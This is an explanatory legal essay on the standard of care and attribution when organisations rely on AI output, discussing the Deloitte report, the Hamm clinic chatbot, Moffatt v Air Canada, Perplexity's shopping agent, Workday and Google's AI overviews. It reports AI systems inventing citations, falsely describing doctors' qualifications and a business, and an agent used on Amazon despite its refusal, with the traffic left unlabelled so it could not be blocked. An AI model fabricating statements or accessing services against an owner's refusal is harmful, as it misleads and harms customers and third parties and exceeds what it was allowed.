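# The legal standard of care for organisations that rely on AI output

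## What negligence law asks of someone who relies on AI output

Negligence is the branch of civil law that requires a person who carelessly causes harm to compensate whoever suffers it. The standard of care is the level of care that the law expects of a reasonable person or organisation in the circumstances. Organisations now file, publish, sell and act on what AI systems produce, and some of that output is wrong, so courts will have to decide how much care an organisation should take before relying on it. Very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), so lawyers infer the likely answer from older negligence cases, court penalties for invented citations, professional guidance and statutes. Statutes, court rules and precedents from higher courts bind a judge, while guidance and scholarship can only persuade.

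Deloitte Australia's report for the Australian government shows the kind of reliance at issue. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the firm to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025, and the department published it. In August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's complaints about the report, which appear in correspondence the department later released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had not written, and cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. It also cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about modular system design, although by the academic's account the article argued against excessive conditions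 on welfare.

The Crawford books are fabrications, where AI output cites or quotes something that does not exist. The use of Carney's article is an inaccuracy, where the source is real but the output misstates it. That citation also gives the wrong title, so it is a mixture of the two. Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed only to AI tools for analysing computer code. In another case, EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in May 2026 because of invented references, according to ACCA's *AI content review is crucial* (2026).

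Deloitte settled the matter with its client, so no court ruled on it. Australian law would have governed any claim, but a claimant in negligence has to prove much the same things across the common law world: duty, breach, causation and loss. The facts still illustrate these elements.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to be careful towards a particular claimant. A consultancy plainly owes one to the client that pays for its advice, but it is much less clear whether it owes one to a stranger who downloads the report from a government website. Courts are reluctant to impose a duty to prevent purely financial loss unless the adviser took on some responsibility towards that reader.

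Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". That admission would be strong but not conclusive evidence of breach, because a firm's own procedures may require more or less than the law does.

The claimant must then show that the breach caused the loss. Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. If so, the department would have made the same decisions if the footnotes had been accurate, and the invented ones caused it little loss beyond embarrassment and staff time. The department, however, wrote that the errors risked undermining the substance of the analysis. A court would have had to decide on the evidence which view was more likely than not to be correct.

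Loss is the damage for which the claimant seeks compensation. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000. The refund was the last instalment of the price, and nobody had assessed what harm the errors did. A report can be careless and embarrassing without giving anyone a good negligence claim.

### How courts set the standard

Judges measure conduct against an objective standard, that of a reasonable person. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified one. By the same reasoning, an organisation could not excuse a bad error by pleading that it was new to AI. Judges also consider what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients had been paralysed by contaminated anaesthetic after operations in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass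 ampoules in disinfectant, which seeped in through invisible cracks. The hospital was not negligent, because nobody in the profession knew of this danger in 1947, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A firm that trusted a chatbot's citations in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 could have some basis for a similar defence. That defence would have been weak for Deloitte in July 2025, when invented references were a well-known defect.

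For work that takes special skill, such as anaesthetising a patient or auditing a computer system, English courts apply the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) rather than the standard of the ordinary reasonable person. John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or manual restraint. One expert witness called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", according to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, while others thought the doctor had acted properly. Mr Justice McNair told the jury to apply the standard of the ordinary skilled person exercising that skill. He said that a doctor who follows a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent merely because other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Lawyers now treat *Bolam* as the test for professional negligence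 in every field, according to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*.

A weakness of *Bolam* is that it can let a profession set the standard by which it is judged. *The Rise of "The Bolam Test"* (1995), an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, criticised judges for deferring to doctors and urged them to take back control of the standard. The House of Lords partly did so in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who did attend would have put a tube into his airway. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that expert support is not enough by itself. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits, and the judge may reject their opinion if it cannot withstand logical analysis. He expected such cases to be rare.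 The boy's claim failed, and a 1998 comment in the Singapore journal was titled *The Bolam Test Lives On*.

Suppose a consultancy defends an unchecked AI-drafted footnote by calling three respected consultants who never check theirs either. Under *Bolam* alone, that might be enough. *Bolitho* entitles the judge to ask those consultants why they don't check, given that the tools were known to invent sources and that looking up a book takes minutes. Saying that everyone is busy would be a poor answer. They would have a better chance if they said that low-stakes internal notes need only spot checks, because they would at least have weighed the risk against the effort of checking.

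American courts set a similar limit on custom. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Weather warnings had gone out by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the federal appeals court in New York still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care is reasonable. (Claims against doctors are a partial exception, since many American states have traditionally let professional custom settle the standard.) The case is relevant to AI both when a trade is slow to adopt a useful tool and when it is slow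 to adopt the checks that the tool needs.

Hand later offered a way of deciding which precautions a reasonable person takes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the attendant was ashore, and the question was whether its owner should have kept somebody aboard. Hand proposed weighing three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss if it happens (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

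B < P × L.

Strictly, the right-hand side of the formula should count only the expected harm that the precaution would prevent, so if a check catches half the errors, only half the expected harm should be counted. Courts seldom put figures into the formula. English judges weigh the same factors without it, and also consider the social value of the activity. The formula is still useful as a way to compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The same model, with the same error rate, can produce a wrong page number in a staff newsletter and a wrong dose in a treatment plan, but the treatment plan calls for more checking.

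### Negligence and its neighbours

Deloitte's refund arose under its contract. The department claimed back the final instalment, arguing that payment depended on a report that "met professional quality standards". A party that promises a result in a contract is in breach if it does not deliver that result, however careful it was. Many professional contracts promise only reasonable skill and care. Claims in contract and negligence then largely overlap, though a claimant in contract can establish a breach without first proving loss.

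Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong even if it was not itself at fault. If a Deloitte employee had carelessly pasted in unchecked citations, the firm would be liable for that carelessness even if its review system was excellent. If the firm had no proper review system, it could also be negligent in its own right, and claimants often plead both forms of liability.

Strict liability, by contrast, does not require carelessness. Product liability is the usual example, where a manufacturer pays for injury caused by a defective product, whatever precautions it took. A new European Union directive expands the definition of "product" to include software and AI systems, as Vos (2026) explained in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a client who only lost money on a bad report would still need to claim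 in contract or negligence.

A judge may also sanction lawyers for misconduct in proceedings before the court, and a regulator may discipline a member of the profession. Neither requires an injured claimant. Vos, the senior judge responsible for civil justice in England and Wales, said that lawyers who let false material go out under their names deserve the professional sanctions they get, whether the error began with a trainee or with a language model. Such rulings reveal a good deal about what judges regard as careless, but they enforce a lawyer's duty to the court, while a negligence claim concerns a duty to the person who lost by the error. A New York case, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, raised both issues. It began as a suit against an architectural firm, for malpractice and breach of contract, over the alleged collapse of a house. The court later considered professional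 discipline because of lawyers' errant citations, but decided that no disciplinary investigation was warranted, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. That decision had no bearing on whether the architects had been careless.

### Where the errors come from

Reasonable care depends on what can foreseeably go wrong, and how language models go wrong is fairly well understood. Developers train these models on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. A model then writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, each one a likely continuation of the text so far. It does not look anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool or database. Predicting text this way works well for facts that many texts repeat, but badly for rare details such as the title and page numbers of a minor article. The model has learned what citations look like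 far better than it has learned that particular one, so it fills in plausible details. Training and testing can make this worse when they reward correct guesses but give no credit for admitting ignorance.

The Crawford footnotes fit this account closely. She wrote *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, but the report credited her with *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, the sort of title one would predict for her in a report on welfare. Noticing the error took knowledge of the field. Chris Rudge, the Sydney University researcher who raised the alarm, said the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

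Giving the model access to a search engine or a library of documents reduces fabrications, since it can then copy a real reference. Inaccuracies are harder to remove. The model may still drop a qualification from a judgment, or cite a real article for a claim that the article does not support. Verification, which means checking output against reliable sources before relying on it, therefore requires more than confirming that a source exists. A search of a library catalogue would have shown that the Crawford books were fabricated, but someone had to read the Carney article to find the error about it. The prose gives little warning of either kind of error, because a model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

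With a system that only drafts, there is at least a moment when a person could read the text before anything happens. An AI agent may remove that moment. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes such agents as systems that can interact with their environment independently, often with little or no human oversight. An agent might read an invoice, look up the supplier, approve the payment and send the money, using the result of each step as the starting point for the next. If it misreads the invoice, the error passes through the later steps and ends as a payment to the wrong firm. Vos mentioned a humbler Australian example, an agent that improperly moved its user up the queue for gym classes. (An AI agent is not an agent in the lawyer's sense, a person with authority to act for someone else and bind them.)

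Autonomy of this kind is also central to the most substantial English document on the subject, the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. Vos chairs the UKJT, which has Ministry of Justice support and is an initiative of LawTech UK, a government-backed programme for legal technology, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement was written by six barristers, Matthew Lavy, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. It covers only non-deliberate harm under English private law and excludes data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities. The statement gives the barristers'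 view of how existing law applies and does not bind any court. However, English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, and may well find this one persuasive.

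## Whether the organisation answers for what its AI says or does

Attribution means treating a system's statement or action as the organisation's own, whether or not the organisation was at fault. It is a separate question from whether the organisation took reasonable care. A retailer that tested its chatbot thoroughly may still answer for a false claim the chatbot makes about a product, much as it would for a misprint in its catalogue. Conversely, a firm that forwards a chatbot's answer unread may be careless without making the answer its own, if it says plainly where the text came from. The UKJT's Legal Statement says that someone who merely passes on AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its truth, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

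### The clinic's chatbot

In May 2026 a German court considered most of the arguments an organisation might raise against having its AI's statements attributed to it. The defendant, Aesthetify GmbH, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, and its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot replied that they were and offered to book an appointment. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training.

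The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company immediately switched the chatbot off. It later restored the chatbot with an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist doctor), and a filter that kept the word out of its answers. The company admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but would not sign an undertaking that carried a penalty for repetition. The association therefore sought an injunction under the German Act against Unfair Competition, which prohibits misleading claims about a business's qualifications.

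The Act applies to a business's own conduct, and Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its conduct. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, so no person had decided to give those answers, and that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused them. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm (case I-4 UKl 3/25) assumed that the chatbot was autonomous but held that this made no difference, because Aesthetify was responsible for running it and had decisive influence over how it dealt with customers. The judges inferred that influence from the fact that the company had easily stopped the false answers once it wanted to. The law firm Härting reads the judgment as a two-part test of responsibility for the tool and sufficient influence over it.

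The Hamm judges addressed the chatbot's opacity by drawing on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts from a customer's answers. That court had treated generating a contract as the company's own commercial act, although no employee took part. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the older software assembled clauses people had written in advance, while the chatbot perhaps did not. They thought this difference did not matter, because in both cases people had decided to put the system on the website in that form.

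A repair that filters out one word shows that a company can stop an error it already knows about, but it is poor evidence that the company could have prevented the next one. The repair may still be enough to attribute the system's answers to the company, because the court required influence over the system rather than over each answer, but it would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

Aesthetify also pointed to its contractor, Curia Consulting GmbH. By the company's account, Curia had developed and configured the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own web pages and lists of common questions, and the parties agreed that these contained no false statement about the directors. Neither point helped. Under section 8(2) of the Act a business answers for the contractors it engages, and correct source text does not excuse a false answer. (The website had at some point advertised the specialist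 titles of other doctors on the staff, so the model may have applied a true statement to the wrong people.)

In some of its remaining defences, Aesthetify tried to make liability depend on fault. German competition law requires businesses such as online marketplaces to take reasonable steps against infringements by the people who use them. Aesthetify said it had not breached this duty because it could not have foreseen the answers. The court replied that the duty concerns wrongs by third parties, and that a chatbot is not a third party. It also declined to apply a 2013 ruling on a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, which had made liability depend on a failure to check, because that ruling belonged to a branch of liability that no longer covers unfair competition.

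The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if they were wrong about this. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, not least because botched procedures have been in the news for years. Aesthetify knew this, since it advertised the titles its other doctors held. A conscientious operator would have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. The repair had shown that the error was easy to prevent, so the company should have prevented it before the launch. The court left open whether it would judge an operator differently if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

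This alternative finding is the part of the judgment closest to negligence. It resembles Learned Hand's formula in that it sets the strict expectations of health care against a few lines of configuration. But the finding was not necessary to the result, so a later court could more easily depart from it.

Finally, Aesthetify argued that the answers could not influence anyone's decision, because the public knows that chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' correct profiles. The court found no general awareness that chatbots make mistakes. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they assume machines make fewer errors. It added that a company that expected its customers to distrust the chatbot would be unlikely to have installed one.

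The court ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the three claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. The association did not have to prove carelessness, or that any patient had relied on the answers or lost money. Fault would matter if the chatbot repeated the claims, because the fine of up to €250,000 applies only to a culpable breach of the order. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Hamm court had given leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions of attribution are new, and DLA Piper described the case that month as on appeal.

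DLA Piper sees the judgment and the Canadian decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a possible sign that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for the chatbots on their own websites. The Hamm injunction fits that reading because it required no proof of fault, but a court would have made the same order, on the same basis, over a printed brochure with the same false titles. A patient claiming damages for negligence would still have to show a lack of care.

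A 2025 California statute, AB 316, rules out one of Aesthetify's arguments. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI autonomously caused the harm, but can still contest causation and foreseeability.

English law would probably also treat the statements of the clinic's chatbot as the clinic's own, whether or not the clinic controlled the chatbot. On the UKJT's analysis, as Slaughter and May describe it, a business may be liable where it holds a chatbot out as communicating on its behalf. Businesses usually imply that they have authorised whatever appears on their websites. To prove negligence, the claimant would still need to identify a careless decision in designing, testing or deploying the chatbot that allowed the false statement.

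Taking care over AI output can make an organisation more likely to answer for it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the barristers suggest that in defamation a person publishes AI output by participating in its publication or authorising it, and that reviewing the output manually beforehand makes them more likely to count as its publisher. A news site that reads its AI-written articles before posting them is therefore more clearly their publisher, though it is also less likely to have been careless.

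### A tool, but whose?

In August 2026, an American appeals court also treated an AI system as a tool, but it attributed the system's activity to the user rather than to the company that made and ran it. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which a user can tell to find or buy something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. All communication with Amazon runs through the user's own computer.

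Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give the Assistant's traffic a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

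The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. The federal Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The judges also relied on the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using an AI-assisted browser.

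The holding is narrow. It concerns the meaning of "access" in two anti-hacking statutes, and the court ruled at a preliminary stage, when it only had to assess whether Amazon was likely to win. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Amazon can still restrict its users through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that, even under the same statutes, the result might be different for an agent that had more autonomy or contacted a website's servers directly.

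Perplexity would probably have been held responsible under the Hamm court's test of influence. The American opinion, as extracted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), describes an Assistant that "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers". That is at least as much influence as Aesthetify had over its chatbot. But the German court was deciding who made a commercial claim, and the American court who entered a computer. Neither decision establishes a general rule that the developer, the deployer or the user answers for what an AI system does.

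The ruling offers little reassurance to organisations that use AI agents. If a purchasing clerk sends the Assistant to a supplier's website that forbids AI agents, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning treats the clerk as the visitor. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now bring similar claims against users.

### Employees and non-delegable duties

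The UKJT's barristers conclude that vicarious liability does not apply to an AI system, even one that does an employee's work. The doctrine makes one person answer for another's wrong, and English law does not recognise an AI system as a person. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the system owes no duties and cannot commit a tort, so there is no wrong of its own for the organisation to answer for. Some scholars would like to extend the doctrine to AI agents, but that would change the law.

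Vicarious liability still applies when an employee uses AI carelessly. According to Whittaker, the legal analysis is the same as for any other wrong by an employee. The claimant must identify a person who was careless, so vicarious liability does not apply where every employee used the system sensibly and it still produced a harmful error.

A non-delegable duty can sometimes fill that gap. An organisation under such a duty may give the task to someone else, but it remains responsible if the work goes wrong through carelessness. English law imposes these duties in only a few relationships. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, hospitals owe a duty to their patients, and those who carry out dangerous work on a highway owe one to the people using it. The UKJT added this topic to its final statement after consultation.

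The barristers' example is an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. According to Mishcon de Reya, the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool to be used. Mills & Reeve note that it may then seek a contribution from the developer. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) argues that non-delegable duties suit AI better than vicarious liability does, since the law does not treat an AI system as "another".

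The developer was at fault in that example, but it is harder to say what should happen if the tool misses a tumour even though the developer, the trust and the radiologist all took reasonable care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor, the UK Supreme Court described the duty as one to ensure that whoever does the work does it carefully. If that wording is taken literally, the patient would still have to prove that some person was careless. A court could instead ask whether a human radiologist who missed the tumour would have been careless, which would bring the trust's position closer to strict liability. *Woodland* does not settle the point, because the contractor there was human.

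Organisations in this field, such as consultancies and retailers, do not usually owe a non-delegable duty of this kind, so their clients and customers will depend on claims in contract, misrepresentation and ordinary negligence.

### When the vendor is the employer's legal agent

An AI system cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person, but the company that supplies it can be, and a long-running American case is testing this. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. All of them turned him down, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

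In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court for Northern California, allowed part of the case to continue. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected a theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. On the facts alleged, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer would have made the decision.

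Workday's customers cannot see how its software scores people. This is a problem for the agency theory, because a principal must normally be able to control its agent. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it. Employers keep that right because they can reconfigure the software, audit its results, override a rejection or end the contract. These powers resemble the ones that persuaded the Hamm judges. But Workday differs from the maker of the spreadsheet in how much of the decision the employer has handed over. The employer's powers do not distinguish the two, since any customer can stop using a product.

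Whether a vendor is the employer's agent is hardest to judge where its software only recommends. Workday's HiredScore, for example, ranks candidates for a recruiter to review. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the ranking, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. The test is sensible, but it makes a vendor's legal status depend on how its customers use the ranking, so the same product could make the vendor an agent of one employer and not of another.

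In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group action on the age claims against Workday, covering a period in which its software processed about 1.1 billion applications. Workday asked in March 2026 for permission to appeal before trial. On 22 June 2026 the judge ruled that it must also face claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, the Act makes an agent directly liable for its own regulated activities, so Workday's liability does not depend on its customers'. Californian regulations from October 2025 also define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated decision system.

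These rulings only allow the plaintiffs to try to prove their allegations. Judge Lin has not found that the software discriminated, and Chang, writing in September 2026, expected the case to take up to a few more years to reach summary judgment. The theory also depends on statutes that expressly mention agents, so it would not automatically apply to a negligence claim. It does not release the employers from liability, and Mobley could have sued them too.

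### A vendor's chatbot and an unapproved tool

Suppose an insurer puts a vendor's chatbot on its website under its own name, and the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage. The Hamm court would attribute the statement to the insurer, and an English court probably would too. Even if the vendor's contract forbade the insurer to change any settings, the insurer could still take the chatbot down, as Aesthetify did first. In England, the restriction would be irrelevant because the insurer had presented the chatbot as its own. The insurer would have a better argument if its website merely linked to the vendor's general assistant, under the vendor's name, with a clear notice that the insurer had not checked the answers. The vendor's promises in the contract determine which of the two companies bears the cost, but they do not bind the customer.

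If the same chatbot also rejected claims before any employee had read them, the vendor's role would start to resemble Workday's in *Mobley*. A court might then hold the vendor liable alongside the insurer, at least under a statute that covers agents. This is a prediction, because *Mobley* concerns hiring rather than insurance.

Suppose a surveying firm forbids public chatbots, but a junior surveyor uses one on a personal phone. The chatbot gives a made-up sale price for a neighbouring house, the surveyor puts the figure into a valuation, and a bank lends too much. The valuation is the firm's statement because it went out in the firm's name, whatever software the surveyor used to draft it. The firm is probably also vicariously liable for the surveyor's carelessness, because the surveyor was doing the firm's work, though in a forbidden way. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862),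 a bus company was liable for the same reason when its driver obstructed a rival's bus against the company's express instructions.

The ban could help the firm answer a separate allegation that it had itself been negligent, if it had made some effort to enforce the ban. The ban would be a defence to vicarious liability only if the employee had stopped acting for the firm altogether. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor published his colleagues' payroll data online, and the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A surveyor who used the chatbot to value a friend's house as a private favour, without mentioning the firm, would not be acting for the firm either.

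## When people may rely on a chatbot's answer

The usual claim for a customer who loses money by trusting a company's chatbot is negligent misrepresentation. Besides showing that the chatbot's answer counts as the company's own, the customer must prove the five elements that the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Queen v. Cognos* (1993): the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss.

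English law requires much the same. The modern claim began with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which the House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty to an advertising agency that relied on the bank's credit reference about a client. The agency still lost because the bank had included a disclaimer that it gave the reference "without responsibility".

### A bereavement fare

In the best-known chatbot ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim about the price of two flights. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days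 of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after the trip.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The employee also said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund. Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted the complaint as alleging it.

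Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The chatbot's answer was misleading, as an airline employee had conceded.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers described this as in effect a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". People often attribute that description to the airline itself. The argument would have been poor even for a human employee, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. DLA Piper points out that the Hamm court later rejected a similar argument about the beauty clinic's chatbot.

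Rivers wrote little about the standard of care. He said that a company must take reasonable care to ensure that its representations are accurate and not misleading, and found that Air Canada had not done so. His reasons mostly concern what one could expect of the customer. Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers had no evidence about who had written or tested the chatbot's answers, because Air Canada offered none.

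Rivers in effect inferred carelessness from the error and the airline's silence. That is defensible when the defendant holds all the evidence, and he openly drew a similar inference about the price of a bereavement fare. If the airline had produced records of sensible testing, it might have defeated the claim on this element, even though the chatbot's answer was wrong.

Rivers also found that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada's best point was that the chatbot's answer linked to a page on this subject with the correct rule, and Moffatt was about to spend several hundred dollars. But the answer was specific and looked complete, so a reader would expect the link to add detail rather than correct the answer. Rivers's view seems right for a question about the company's own rules. It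 would be harder to defend if the chatbot had told Moffatt to read the policy page before booking.

In assessing the loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. He valued each flight at about C$380, the price an Air Canada employee had quoted over the telephone. After taxes and charges, the difference between that value and what Moffatt paid came to C$650.88. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 in the decision, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.) With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

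The case is weak authority, although lawyers around the world have treated it as a leading one. In October 2026, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha still turned to it first when considering the position in South Africa (*An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*). But the tribunal decides small claims informally, in this case without an oral hearing, and its decisions do not bind any court. The airline, represented by an employee, failed to file the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so Rivers never had to decide whether those terms protected it.

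The chatbot may not have been generative. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before ChatGPT's release. An employee may have written the answer into a script that nobody corrected. If so, the carelessness was of a familiar kind, and the decision offers little guidance about a language model that makes up a policy.

### Statements that a company makes or adopts

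No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a person or company, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). Reasoning from general principles, the UKJT's barristers conclude that a person or company may be liable for a misstatement if a chatbot makes it on their behalf or if they adopt it, according to A&O Shearman's summary. According to Morgan's *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a company that does not present the chatbot as speaking for it can still be liable if it states or implies that the chatbot's statements are correct.

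Whether someone has adopted a statement depends on the facts. Suppose an insurance broker asks a public chatbot whether a policy covers subsidence. If the broker pastes the answer into an email to a client as advice, the broker has adopted it. Forwarding the answer with a note that it came from a chatbot and is unchecked is probably not adoption, though a client who pays for advice could complain that the broker gave none.

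The claimant must still identify a careless decision behind the false answer, and a passenger in Moffatt's position could hardly know how an airline had tested its chatbot. The Misrepresentation Act 1967 helps some English claimants. If a company's false statement leads someone into a contract with it, the company must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. That will be difficult if nobody at the company saw the statement before the customer did. Its best evidence would probably be its test results and the source material it gave the chatbot.

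Deceit is much harder to prove, because the developer or user must have intended the false output, or been reckless about whether it was true, and must have intended someone to believe it.

### False statements about other people

In a misrepresentation claim, the person who believed the chatbot is the one who suffered the loss. Courts in Munich and Georgia have ruled on a different kind of complaint, brought by people whom an AI system had falsely described to someone else.

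The Munich case began with a Google search for a local publisher's online shop together with the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's "AI overview", a summary its model writes in response to a search, contained the claim that there were signs of scams and dubious practices, a description of the supposed tricks, and advice on what to do about them. The model had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. One of its sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

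The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, referred the companies to an online form, and three weeks later asked for more information. The publisher says a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

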